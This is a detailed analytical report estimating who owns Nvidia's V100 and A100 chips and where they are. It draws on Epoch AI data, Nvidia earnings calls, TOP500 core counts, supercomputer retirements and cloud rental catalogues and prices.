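The 2022 figure is the most useful of the four because it covers a full year, the one in which Nvidia sold the most A100s. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), Kress said cloud providers accounted for about 40% of data-center revenue over the previous four quarters. That is close to Epoch's 42% for the four big American clouds, though Nvidia's group also included specialist GPU clouds. Kress also said that cloud revenue had grown much faster than the rest of the data-center business that year, so cloud providers' share must have been less than 40% in 2021, when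 Nvidia sold only slightly fewer A100s.

Large cloud providers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue had passed half by the quarter to January 2024, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary*. Hardly any A100s were still being sold by then, so the increase came from H100 sales. If we add Meta's 11% to the cloud companies' share for 2022, and less for earlier years, the five hyperscalers probably bought 40 to 50% of the V100s and A100s. Epoch's 53% looks a little high for these chips.

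### Banks, retailers and oil companies

If the hyperscalers bought less than half of the old chips, ordinary businesses bought many of the rest. Their purchases are much harder to trace. Nvidia named some of these businesses on its calls, usually to show investors how widely its products were spreading. The February 2020 transcript in AlphaStreet's *NVIDIA Corp* (2020) mentions American Express, PayPal, Walmart, Domino's, the US Postal Service and the Italian energy company Eni, which had announced what Nvidia described as the world's fastest industrial supercomputer built on its GPUs.

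Except for Eni's machine, these examples are weak evidence of who has V100s. American Express and PayPal are listed as running finished models on Nvidia hardware, but many customers chose the T4 for that work. Walmart and the Postal Service are cited as examples of organizations with a lot of data to analyze, with no details about which chips they used or whether they owned them.

Orders from drug and car companies are even easier to misread. On the February 2021 call, Nvidia reported significant orders from GE, Siemens and Oxford Nanopore, but under workstation graphics, a separate business from data-center chips. It also named several carmakers, mainly as buyers of in-vehicle processors. Tesla is the only carmaker for which Epoch gives a total. Tesla put its training capacity at 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. Epoch thinks most or all of it is Nvidia hardware, but Tesla did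 not break it down by chip.

There is better evidence that financial companies are large owners. Kress listed finance among the strongest industries in 2021 and called it one of Nvidia's largest in 2023, when Nvidia announced a partnership with Deutsche Bank. But the bank planned to use Nvidia's software both on its own premises and in the cloud, and nobody said how many chips were involved.

Enterprises also tended to buy through intermediaries. CRN quotes a manager at World Wide Technology, a reseller in St. Louis, as saying that its Nvidia business had grown 400% in three years and reached nine digits, or at least $100 million. The firm had put hundreds of people to work on it. Such resellers would have delivery addresses that Nvidia may lack, so they would be a good place for an inspector to start looking for servers in corporate basements.

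Businesses became less likely to buy servers outright during the A100's life. By early 2023, Kress was saying that enterprises were moving to a "cloud-first approach", which was one reason the cloud companies' share had grown. Businesses that own legacy accelerators are therefore more likely to have V100s and early A100s than late A100s.

### Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle and CoreWeave are now among the biggest owners of Nvidia chips, but both grew large mainly after the A100's time. In October 2022, Oracle announced that it would add tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs to its cloud, expanding its A100 service and later offering the H100. It didn't say how many of each it was buying. The order was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle Buys Tens of Thousands of Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs*.

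Applying Epoch's 5% share to the A100s sold in 2022 and 2023 would give Oracle about 45,000 of them. At Epoch's prices, those would cost $450 million to $675 million, so the order could account for them only if it was large and consisted mostly of A100s. The true number is probably lower, because Oracle could have bought 5% of the chips sold in 2024 without having bought close to 5% of those sold in 2021. Its capital spending was about $7 billion in both 2022 and 2023, and a general move into cloud computing explains much of that. Spending reached $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, long after Nvidia had stopped selling the A100.

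CoreWeave is a clearer case because it disclosed its fleet when it prepared to go public. At the end of 2022 it had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of power, or about 590 watts per GPU, including its share of the server. An A100 module would need more than 800 watts if its server overhead were proportional to an H100's. Epoch concludes that CoreWeave had a mixture of A100s and cards that use less power, including RTX graphics cards. Even if all 17,000 had been A100s, they would have been little more than 1% of the A100s sold by then.

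Epoch leaves these chips out of its dataset because it cannot tell how many of each kind there were. To estimate how many H100s CoreWeave added in 2023, it assumes that the company retired half of its old fleet that year, though CoreWeave did not report doing so. That would leave about 8,500 older GPUs of all types. The assumption frees up 5 megawatts in Epoch's calculation and is consistent with the company's total of 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023.

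CoreWeave had 250,000 GPUs a year after that, most of them H100s, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. Epoch thinks CoreWeave is probably now the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia computing power. It may own fewer legacy accelerators than some universities.

### What Chinese companies bought lawfully

Epoch estimates that Chinese customers probably bought 10 to 20% of the A100s sold before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. If the modeled sales figures are right, Nvidia had sold 705,000 A100s by the end of 2021 and sold roughly 500,000 more over the next nine months, for a total of about 1.2 million. China's share would be 120,000 to 240,000. Adding the 121,000 A800s gives 240,000 to 360,000 chips, or 14 to 21% of all the A100s and A800s ever sold. This total excludes smuggled chips.

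The A800 part of that sum is uncertain because Epoch inferred it from Chinese customers' spending, and Nvidia may also have sold the chip outside China. No comparable estimate exists for V100s. The October 2022 rule did not cover them because their links run at half its threshold speed, so Chinese firms could keep buying them after losing access to the A100.

High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns the AI developer DeepSeek, is the best-documented Chinese holder. DeepSeek's engineers described in 2024 how it had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls, using cards instead of modules. That would be 4 to 8% of all the A100s sold to China.

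The large internet companies bought more, but most of the evidence is about orders, not deliveries. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year. Epoch estimates that 93,000 A800s were sold in 2023. The similar figures give each other some support, although Epoch's estimate relies on the *Financial Times*'s price of $10,000 per chip. The US government banned further sales in October, so some of the order may never have arrived. If most of it did, these four companies have most of the world's A800s.

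Some of these firms already used Nvidia's data-center chips when the V100 was current. In February 2020, Nvidia told investors that Alibaba's and Baidu's recommendation systems ran on its hardware. Years later, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* still described Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek as relying primarily on Nvidia. Neither source shows how many V100s or A100s each company has kept.

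### How concentrated the purchases were

By Epoch's 2024 shares, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google together bought 48% of the chips. That sounds like a market in few hands. Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the shares and so gives extra weight to the largest buyers. It equals 1 if a single company buys everything and approaches 0 if the buyers are many and small. With Oracle included, the five shares give

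0.21² + 0.11² + 0.08² + 0.08² + 0.05² ≈ 0.07.

The result equals the chance that two chips picked at random went to the same buyer. A market split equally among 14 companies would give the same result. US competition authorities consider a market moderately concentrated only when the index reaches 0.10.

The sum leaves out the other 47% of purchases, but they can't change it much. The index would rise most if the remaining buyers were as large as possible. If they were the size of Oracle, with nine companies at 5% each and one at the last 2%, the index would reach 0.09. Uncertainty about the leaders' shares also matters little. Giving Microsoft and Meta 16% each, in line with Omdia's estimates for 2023, leaves the index at 0.07. If the five bought only 40% of the legacy chips, in the same proportions, it falls to 0.04.

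The five hyperscalers bought 40 to 50% of the A100s and Chinese companies bought 10 to 20%. The remaining 30 to 50%, or roughly 500,000 to 800,000 chips, went to many other buyers, including smaller clouds, universities, government laboratories and businesses in many industries. A US official could learn about nearly half of the A100s by writing to five American companies, but finding the rest might take thousands of letters, and the official would not know where to send most of them.

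Resale has probably spread the chips among more owners. Epoch's data record acquisitions, so if Microsoft sold a thousand A100s to a dozen small firms, the chips would still count as Microsoft's.

Ownership of newer hardware is more concentrated than that of V100s and A100s. The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of the difference comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's total at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, with its own TPUs accounting for almost 4 million. If only Nvidia chips are counted, the five owned around 60%, still more than their likely share of V100s and A100s.

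China's share, by contrast, has fallen. Its companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, again excluding smuggled chips, but they had lawfully bought perhaps three or four times that share of the A100s and A800s. A search for older AI chips would therefore depend more on Chinese cooperation than a search for new ones would.

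## Clusters whose owners are on record

Some owners publish how many V100s and A100s they have, either to advertise a machine or because taxpayers paid for it. Air Street, a venture capital firm, collects these figures for its annual State of AI Report. The report's *Compute Index Sources*, with data to 1 October 2026, lists eleven A100 clusters. Meta's Research SuperCluster is the largest, with 16,000 chips. Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, has 13,824, and Perlmutter, at a US Department of Energy computing center in California, has 7,168. Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory, has 2,240, and the Japanese company SoftBank has about 2,000.

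The other six are much smaller national or university machines: Berzelius in Sweden (752), Alps in Switzerland (576), Delta in Illinois (440), Jean Zay in France (416), ASPIRE 2A in Singapore (352) and Gadi in Australia (16).

Together the eleven clusters have 43,784 A100s, or 2.6% of the roughly 1.7 million A100s and A800s sold since 2020. That is about 5% of the 896,000 A100s that Epoch AI counts as sold from February 2022, but Epoch's count starts too late for a fair comparison because Perlmutter was already running in 2021.

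### Why public machines dominate the index

Public bodies own 25,784 of these chips, or 59%. Their share of all A100s must be lower. At 59%, they would own about a million A100s and everyone else would own 700,000, but the five American hyperscalers alone probably bought 680,000 to 850,000, and Chinese companies another 240,000 to 360,000.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) explains that national supercomputers publish exact figures, while private fleets are much larger and harder to observe. The index therefore records Gadi's 16 A100s but none of Microsoft's, although Epoch's shares imply that Microsoft bought 188,000 in 2022 and 2023.

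Even a company that publishes can take years to appear in the index. The index had 41,208 A100s in July 2026. The total has since risen by 2,576, which equals the SoftBank and Alps entries combined, so Air Street probably added both over the summer. SoftBank's cluster had been running since September 2023.

### Counting chips in the TOP500

The TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, fills many of the gaps. Owners who want a place on it run a standard test, solving a huge set of linear equations, and submit the result. The ranking lists a total number of "cores" for each machine, which combines CPU cores with the processing blocks inside the accelerators. An A100 normally counts as 108 cores and a V100 as 80, so anyone who knows how the servers are built can work out the number of accelerators.

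Take Christofari Neo, a machine owned by the Russian bank Sber's cloud company. It consists of Nvidia's standard A100 servers, each with two 64-core processors and eight A100s:

(2 × 64) + (8 × 108) = 992 cores per server.

TOP500 (2026) lists the machine with 98,208 cores. At 992 cores and eight A100s per server, that is 99 servers and 792 A100s. The method also reproduces the index's figure for Berzelius, which the ranking splits into two parts with 480 and 272 chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) checked a similar method against machines with known chip counts before relying on it in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

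According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), 276 systems in the June 2026 ranking have accelerators. Of these, 62 use chips from the A100's generation and 107 use chips from the H100's. Only 27 new systems joined in November, the fewest TOP500 has recorded, so the June figures are still nearly current.

Ranks 101 to 400 of the June ranking include about 28,000 A100s that are missing from the index. Microsoft has 5,248 of them, in four clusters of 1,312 chips each, three in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The identical sizes suggest that Microsoft tested a standard block of servers in each region. If so, the figure is a poor guide to how many A100s it has there.

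Yandex, the Russian internet company, has 3,704 A100s in three clusters. With Sber's 792, that makes about 4,500 in Russia, which has no A100 entry in the index. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras has 3,072, also in three clusters. In South Korea, SK Telecom has 1,240, Kakao 992 and KT 792, and an unnamed government body has 480.

Germany has no A100 entry in the index either, but it has more A100s on record than Perlmutter does. The largest German A100 machine, JUWELS Booster at the Jülich research center, has 3,744 in the November 2024 results of HPCG, a companion ranking to TOP500 based on a different test. TOP500 lists Raven at the Max Planck Society (768), HoreKa in Karlsruhe (716), a cluster at the research network Hessian.AI (576) and one at the AI company Aleph Alpha (512). The German total is about 7,800, including JURECA, also at Jülich, and university clusters in Göttingen and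 Erlangen.

Academic and national centers elsewhere tend to have a few hundred GPUs each. Examples are MeluXina in Luxembourg (800), LANTA in Thailand (704), AIRAWAT in India (656), Narval in Canada (636) and Karolina in the Czech Republic (576). Smaller clusters on the TOP500 list include Athena in Poland (384) and Aquarius at the University of Tokyo (360).

Nvidia has 4,480 A100s in its Selene machine, according to the core total in the November 2025 ranking from TOP500 (2025). Adding Selene, JUWELS Booster and the 28,000 chips from ranks 101 to 400 to the State of AI Report's index brings the total to about 80,000 A100s with a named owner. This is a minimum, since it omits other machines near the top and bottom of the ranking. It is less than 5% of the A100s and A800s Nvidia sold, and equals about 26,000 H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of Colossus 1, a single Hopper cluster in the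 same index.

Public bodies own about 49% of the 80,000 GPUs, compared with 59% of those in the index. Each new source of company data lowers the public share, which drops to 43% if the 10,000 A100s of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer are added.

### The V100s are mostly in oil companies

By the same method, the largest V100 machine in the June 2026 TOP500 ranking is Saudi Aramco's Dammam-7, in 96th place. Its core total corresponds to 7,912 chips. Pangea III, owned by the French oil company Total, has 3,384, and Petrobras has 3,264 in two clusters, on top of its A100s. These three companies own 14,560 V100s, more than half of the 26,900 in the machines below that have not shut down.

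Counting Eni would raise the oil industry's share further. Its HPC5, the machine Nvidia praised to investors in 2020, ranked just below Dammam-7 in the June 2025 HPCG results, so it probably has several thousand V100s as well. But Eni has since installed two much faster supercomputers with AMD chips and could retire HPC5 without losing much computing power.

Tesla is harder to place. The index credits it with a cluster of roughly 66,000 H100-equivalents but has no A100 entry for it.

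The table includes owners with at least 750 chips of one type. The last column gives the latest listing, or the date the owner shut the machine down. "Index only" means the count comes from the State of AI Report and no recent ranking supports it.

| Owner and machine | Country | Chip | Count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Research SuperCluster | United States | A100 | 16,000 | Index only |
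| EuroHPC and CINECA, Leonardo | Italy | A100 | 13,824 | Ranked June 2026 |
| NERSC, Perlmutter | United States | A100 | 7,168 | Ranked November 2025 |
| Microsoft, four Azure clusters | United States, Netherlands | A100 | 5,248 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Nvidia, Selene | United States | A100 | 4,480 | Ranked November 2025 |
| Jülich, JUWELS Booster | Germany | A100 | 3,744 | Ranked November 2024 |
| Yandex, three clusters | Russia | A100 | 3,704 | Ranked June 2026 |
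| Petrobras, three clusters | Brazil | A100 | 3,072 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Argonne, Polaris | United States | A100 | 2,240 | Index only |
| SoftBank | Japan | A100 | about 2,000 | Index only |
| SK Telecom, Titan | South Korea | A100 | 1,240 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Kakao | South Korea | A100 | 992 | Ranked June 2026 |
| LuxProvide, MeluXina | Luxembourg | A100 | 800 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Sber, Christofari Neo | Russia | A100 | 792 | Ranked June 2026 |
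| KT | South Korea | A100 | 792 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Max Planck Society, Raven | Germany | A100 | 768 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Jülich, JURECA | Germany | A100 | 756 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Linköping, Berzelius | Sweden | A100 | 752 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Summit | United States | V100 | 27,648 | Retired November 2024 |
| Lawrence Livermore, Sierra | United States | V100 | 17,280 | Shut down October 2025 |
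| Saudi Aramco, Dammam-7 | Saudi Arabia | V100 | 7,912 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Total, Pangea III | France | V100 | 3,384 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Petrobras, two clusters | Brazil | V100 | 3,264 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Nvidia, two clusters | United States | V100 | 2,560 | Ranked June 2026 |
| NCHC, Taiwania 2 | Taiwan | V100 | 2,016 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Rensselaer Polytechnic, AiMOS | United States | V100 | 1,500 | Ranked June 2026 |
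| G42, Artemis | United Arab Emirates | V100 | 1,296 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Sber, Christofari | Russia | V100 | 1,200 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Atomic energy and quantum science agencies | Japan | V100 | 1,088 | Ranked June 2026 |
| CNRS, Jean Zay | France | V100 | 1,044 | Ranked June 2026 |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, TX-GAIA | United States | V100 | 884 | Ranked June 2026 |
| Simon Fraser University, Cedar | Canada | V100 | 768 | Ranked June 2026 |

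### Which of them still run

A place in the TOP500 is weak evidence that a machine still works. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory shut down Sierra in October 2025, and a month later the list still ranked it 23rd. Owners submit a result once, and it stays until faster machines push it off the bottom or someone withdraws it. In June 2026 the list still ranked a Meta cluster 399th, under the name Facebook. That cluster was built with P100s, the generation before the V100.

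Leonardo is one of the clusters more likely to still be running. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the ranking, put it 12th in June, and its operator is adding 166 servers with H100s, which suggests the site won't close soon. The center that runs Perlmutter is already installing a small early-access system for its successor, Doudna. Simon Fraser University's Cedar, in Canada, may already be gone, since the university now has a newer cluster with H100s in the ranking.

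The index also doesn't show which clusters have been retired, because it sorts them only into deployed, installing and announced. Its source for Meta's 16,000 A100s is a company blog post, and Meta could have moved half of them to other work since then without anyone outside the company noticing.

The name TOP500 lists for a machine isn't always the owner's. It lists one Amazon cloud cluster under Descartes Labs, which appears to be the tenant. It attributes a 624-chip A100 machine in Japan to an unnamed "Research Institute". Leonardo's entry lists both CINECA, an Italian university consortium, and EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, so Italy might not be able to decide alone what happens to the machine.

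### What happened to Summit

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the largest V100 machine on record. The laboratory had planned to shut it down at the start of 2024 but kept it running because staff thought scientists could still use it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. By then it had served researchers for almost six years.

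Nobody kept all of Summit running, which is understandable given its power use. It drew 13 megawatts, enough for 8,000 to 9,000 H100s with their servers and cooling, by the power formula that Pilz and colleagues use. Its 27,648 V100s were equivalent to only about 3,500 H100s in 16-bit training, or 1,700 by Epoch's rule.

There appears to be no public record of what Oak Ridge did with the V100s. The best-documented part of the shutdown is the storage system, Alpine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024) describes how staff shredded more than 32,000 hard drives to protect users' data, then recycled them. The money from the metal went back into the laboratory's budget. Protecting data wouldn't require shredding the V100s, because their memory loses its contents when the power goes off.

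Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020) describes how a recycling contractor dismantled Titan, the laboratory's supercomputer before Summit. The contractor took the cabinets apart by hand, sorted the parts by material, and shredded the circuit boards, processors and GPUs for their precious metals. If the laboratory treated Summit the same way, its V100s no longer exist. But a five-year-old V100 still had buyers in 2024, so Oak Ridge had more reason to sell Summit's GPUs, or give them to other laboratories, than it had with Titan's.

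Workers took apart Sierra's 240 racks after it was shut down, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*. Sierra belonged to the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, so its hardware seems more likely to have been destroyed than resold, but the dismantling doesn't prove that.

The two machines had 44,928 V100s between them, about 5% of the most that Nvidia is likely to have sold and far more than all the V100s in the table that remain in the ranking. Both laboratories belong to the federal government, so disposal records should exist, and an inspector could ask for them. Without those records, it is unclear whether the chips were scrapped or are in several thousand second-hand servers.

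### What a wider search found

Pilz and colleagues made the broadest public attempt to catalog AI clusters. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer", "V100 cluster" and "A100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day steps. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts of any clusters they mentioned. The researchers removed duplicates and checked the remaining candidates, about 2,500, by hand. They also drew on the TOP500, Epoch's list of notable AI models and searches by two Chinese-language analysts.

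The result was 501 clusters from 2019 to 2025 and another 225 from earlier years. To calculate the ownership and country shares, the researchers dropped planned systems, likely duplicates and doubtful entries, which left 470 clusters.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 10% of the AI chips made in 2023 and 2024, and about 15% of those held by the largest companies in early 2025. It has about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it covers government machines better than private ones.

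By their count, companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest belonged to public-private partnerships. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance and China about 15%.

Those 2025 shares are a poor guide to who owns V100s and A100s, because they are shares of arithmetic performance, and new chips dominate the total. The largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 H100s and H200s. It performed 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 16 bits, as much as 1.6 million V100s, which is nearly twice as many as Nvidia is likely to have sold.

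The dataset also excludes small clusters, and the cutoff has risen over time. A system is included only if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started up. That threshold was about 276 V100s in early 2019, when Summit led, and 6,400 A100s by March 2025, when Colossus led. A cluster built that month from 5,000 used A100s would not be in the data.

The shares for 2019 to 2022 are a better guide to old chips. From 2019 to 2021, V100s provided more than 90% of the performance of the leading systems, so the early shares mostly reflect V100s. At the start of 2019, the United States had about 70% of total performance and China about 20%.

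Those figures need adjusting because Summit and Sierra have shut down. If the two machines are included, public bodies and universities own 73% of the V100s in the table above, and the United States has 69%, almost the same as its share in the 2019 data. Excluding them lowers the public and university share to 27% and the American share to 18%, so companies own most of the remaining V100s in the table, and most are outside the United States.

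The 18% is certainly too low for V100s in general, because cloud companies bought large numbers of them and have little reason to take machines from paying customers to run a test for the TOP500. But the change shows that the 2019 public share is out of date. For the A100, which went on sale as companies were overtaking governments, the private share must be well over half, given how many the hyperscalers bought.

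China's share is the most doubtful part of the early data. It reached about 40% at the start of 2022, and Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether the rise was real or came from their low coverage. They also included Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system with more than 100,000 domestically designed processors and no Nvidia chips, which would raise the country's share. China's estimated 14 to 21% share of A100 and A800 purchases is a better guide.

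Chinese owners are also the hardest to identify by name. According to Pilz and colleagues, they stopped submitting machines to the TOP500 in 2022. The one big exception since then is the current number one, which uses its own processors. In the June 2026 ranking, none of the V100 or A100 systems ranked 101 to 400 is in China. Pilz and colleagues found Chinese clusters by other means but withheld identifying details because Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports had disappeared or started serving malware.

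### Clusters too small to rank

Most university departments with A100s have too few to appear in any of these sources. IARA, a Brazilian machine with 200 A100s, ranked 369th in June 2026. At the same performance per chip, reaching 400th place would have taken about 180 A100s. Judging by Sber's older Christofari, it would have taken nearly 600 V100s. A department with ten eight-chip servers would have only 80 chips, far too few in either case.

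Research papers give a very rough idea of how many chips this leaves out. Air Street Press tracks which chips AI researchers name in their papers, and projects 15,327 mentions of the A100 for 2026, about the same as in 2025. Mentions of the V100 are down 34%. If every eight-chip A100 server produced one such paper a year, there would be 123,000 A100s, or 12,000 if each server produced ten.

Both numbers could be too high or too low. Many authors rent their A100s or use one of the large machines in the table, which raises the estimate. Other university chips run physics or biology simulations and never appear in an AI paper, which lowers it. A total in the tens of thousands seems plausible. That would be of the same order as the 39,000 A100s that public bodies have on record, but a small part of the 1.7 million sold.

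## What clouds still rent out, and where

Cloud companies keep their chip counts secret, but they publish catalogues showing which chips their servers contain and where the servers are, because customers need to know both. If a catalogue offers A100s in Seoul, there are almost certainly working A100s in South Korea. Catalogues also cover the hyperscalers' fleets, which cluster records mostly miss.

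### Two censuses of cloud regions

In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins mapped where clouds rent out AI chips. In October 2023 they checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). For each cloud region, a group of linked data centers around one city, they recorded whether customers could rent V100s, A100s, H100s, A800s or H800s. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong as a country, and 101 of those regions offered at least one of the chips. V100s were available in 81 regions, A100s in 48 and H100s in nine.

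| Legacy accelerators on offer, October 2023 | Countries |
|---|---|
| V100s and A100s | Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Japan, Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| A100s only | Israel, Italy, Sweden |
| V100s only | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey |
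| Neither | Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway, Philippines, Poland, Qatar, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

China had 27 cloud regions with V100s or A100s, and the United States had 22. In China, 19 regions offered V100s and nine offered A100s, so only one can have offered both. At least 13 American regions offered both.

A country's place in the table is a poor indicator of which GPUs its own companies have. The census found no cloud GPUs in the United Arab Emirates, where G42 has V100s, and only V100s in Brazil, where Petrobras has A100s. None of the six providers had a region in Russia, but Yandex and Sber have A100s there.

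Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no A800s for rent anywhere, although Alibaba and Tencent had ordered them in bulk that year. The companies were presumably using any that had arrived for their own work. One expert the researchers interviewed thought smuggled chips would also end up in private clusters, because a cloud that openly rented them out could lose its supply of legal Nvidia chips.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the exercise in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European providers to cover about 70% of the global market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, and that these were in 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training, and the other nine had only chips suited to running finished models.

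Brazil was the only South American country left. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s and no newer chips. The second census covered the same six companies and others, so providers had most likely stopped renting out those V100s.

In the second census, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI chips in data centers run by their own companies. The count leaves out small local clouds, so it may understate what other countries have.

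The OECD now runs an automated version of the survey and updates it regularly. Its software queries seven providers' catalogues for each availability zone, a subdivision of a region that contains one or more data centers. The survey does not yet cover Oracle, CoreWeave or Huawei. The chips it found include the A800, so at least one provider now rents it out.

The OECD rates each zone by its best chip, so a zone with both V100s and Nvidia's latest chips gets the same rating as one with only the latest chips. Finding old hardware requires the separate counts by chip model. The OECD also rates the A100 as capable of training and the V100 as capable only of adjusting and running existing models. Developers have trained dozens of notable models on V100s, and a government with enough V100s could do the same, though the OECD's distinction is reasonable advice for a company choosing a chip today.

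### Which offers have ended

Microsoft has gone furthest in withdrawing V100s. It set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for its V100-based NCv3 machines but gave some regions more time. The last extensions, for one region in India, one in China and two for the US government, ran out on 30 June 2026.

Microsoft also had a larger V100 machine, the NDv2, with eight linked modules and a fast network between servers. It was still available to rent in eight regions in April 2026, according to CloudPrice's *Standard_ND40rs_v2*, so the NCv3 notice did not cover all of Microsoft's V100s.

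Microsoft seems to be keeping its A100s for now. In Naili's *Clarification Needed* (2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer asked whether the A100 machines were also being retired. A moderator replied in September 2025 that Microsoft had announced no plan to retire them.

Amazon has been slower to drop the V100. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 previous generation instances* lists its V100 servers as previous generation but still supported. Cloudera's *Deprecation Notices* says Amazon is phasing out its smallest V100 machine and tells customers to move off it immediately. The largest V100 machine, with eight 32-gigabyte V100s, was still on sale in Virginia, Oregon, Ireland and Tokyo in November 2026, according to RunsOn's *p3dn EC2 instance family*. Amazon's main A100 server is available in 15 regions.

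Google Cloud has announced no end date for the V100 or the A100. Its shutdown schedule in September 2026 included the P100, which ended that month, and the T4, which ends in August 2027. The T4 is newer than the V100, so Google doesn't always retire its oldest chips first. It gave a year's notice for each GPU on the schedule. If it does the same for the V100, customers should be able to rent one until at least September 2027.

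Nvidia is making the V100 harder for clouds to keep renting out. According to Nvidia's *End of Life Notices*, version 8 of the infrastructure software in its AI Enterprise package no longer supports the chip, so customers with V100s have to stay on version 7.

### Executives' reasons to praise old chips

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company's A100s were all booked, according to CNBC. But CoreWeave was still small when the A100 was current, so he was describing a small fleet.

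Intrator also has an interest in the question. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. If a company buys $600 million of servers, that schedule gives it an expense of $100 million a year. Over four years, the expense would be $150 million a year, and reported annual profits would be $50 million lower. Investors who doubt that GPUs last six years therefore doubt the profits too. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly.

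Rental prices are better evidence, since customers actually pay them.

### What the chips rent for

Amazon rents out its A100s in servers that hold eight each. The standard price is for "on-demand" servers, which customers can start and stop when they like. They pay less if they commit to one or three years. The cheapest option is often a "spot" server, which uses spare capacity that Amazon can take back at short notice.

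| Amazon servers in Virginia | Date | Price per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A100, on demand | December 2026 | $2.74 |
| A100, one-year commitment | July 2026 | $1.74 |
| A100, three-year commitment | July 2026 | $1.17 |
| A100, spot, cheapest zone | July 2026 | $1.10 |
| V100, on demand | November 2026 | $3.90 |
| V100, spot | November 2026 | $0.39 |

The December price comes from CloudPrice's *p4d.24xlarge* and the July prices from Holori's *AWS p4d.24xlarge Price*. The V100 prices are RunsOn's.

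A V100 costs more to rent on demand than an A100, which is two and a half times as fast. The main reason is that Amazon cut the A100's price by up to 33% in June 2025, according to AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances accelerated by NVIDIA* (2025), but did not include the V100 in the cut. Customers who still pay the full V100 price probably have old software they don't want to move.

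The A100's on-demand price has not changed in 2026, but its spot price appears to have gone up. An eight-chip server averaged $10.32 an hour across Amazon's four Virginia zones in May, according to DoiT's *AWS EC2 p4d.24xlarge*. That average was $12.72 in DoiT's June figures and $14.80 in Holori's July figures. Spot prices can move a lot within a day, so three snapshots are weak evidence of a trend.

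Spot discounts also give a rough idea of how much hardware is idle. In Virginia and Tokyo, the discount on V100s is 90%, the most Amazon advertises, which suggests that many are idle. The discount on A100s in Virginia in July ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the zone, which supports Intrator's claim that people still want them.

### What a listing leaves out

A region with ten A100s and a region with 10,000 can have identical catalogue entries. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed, including three from large cloud companies, could not or would not give numbers. They said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a handful of customers can use them at once, and that American regions probably have more of any given chip than regions elsewhere.

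Cloud providers tell even large customers little about how much capacity each region has. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023), a plan for processing data from two particle physics experiments, describes this information as confidential. Providers' staff will recommend a region big enough for the job but give few details.

AWS came closest to disclosing quantities in 2025, when it cut its prices and announced that customers could now get A100 servers on demand "at-scale" in Seoul, Sydney, London and central Canada. It did not define "at-scale", but the announcement suggests that large on-demand orders had been hard to fill there before.

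Counting catalogue entries can also count the same chips twice, because one type of chip may appear under several services. In April 2026, Amazon's managed machine-learning service offered V100s in 12 regions, according to CloudPrice's *ml.p3.16xlarge*. Those chips may come from the same pool as Amazon's ordinary V100 servers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that the total can also grow without anyone buying a chip, when a company no longer needs its private cluster and opens it to outside customers.

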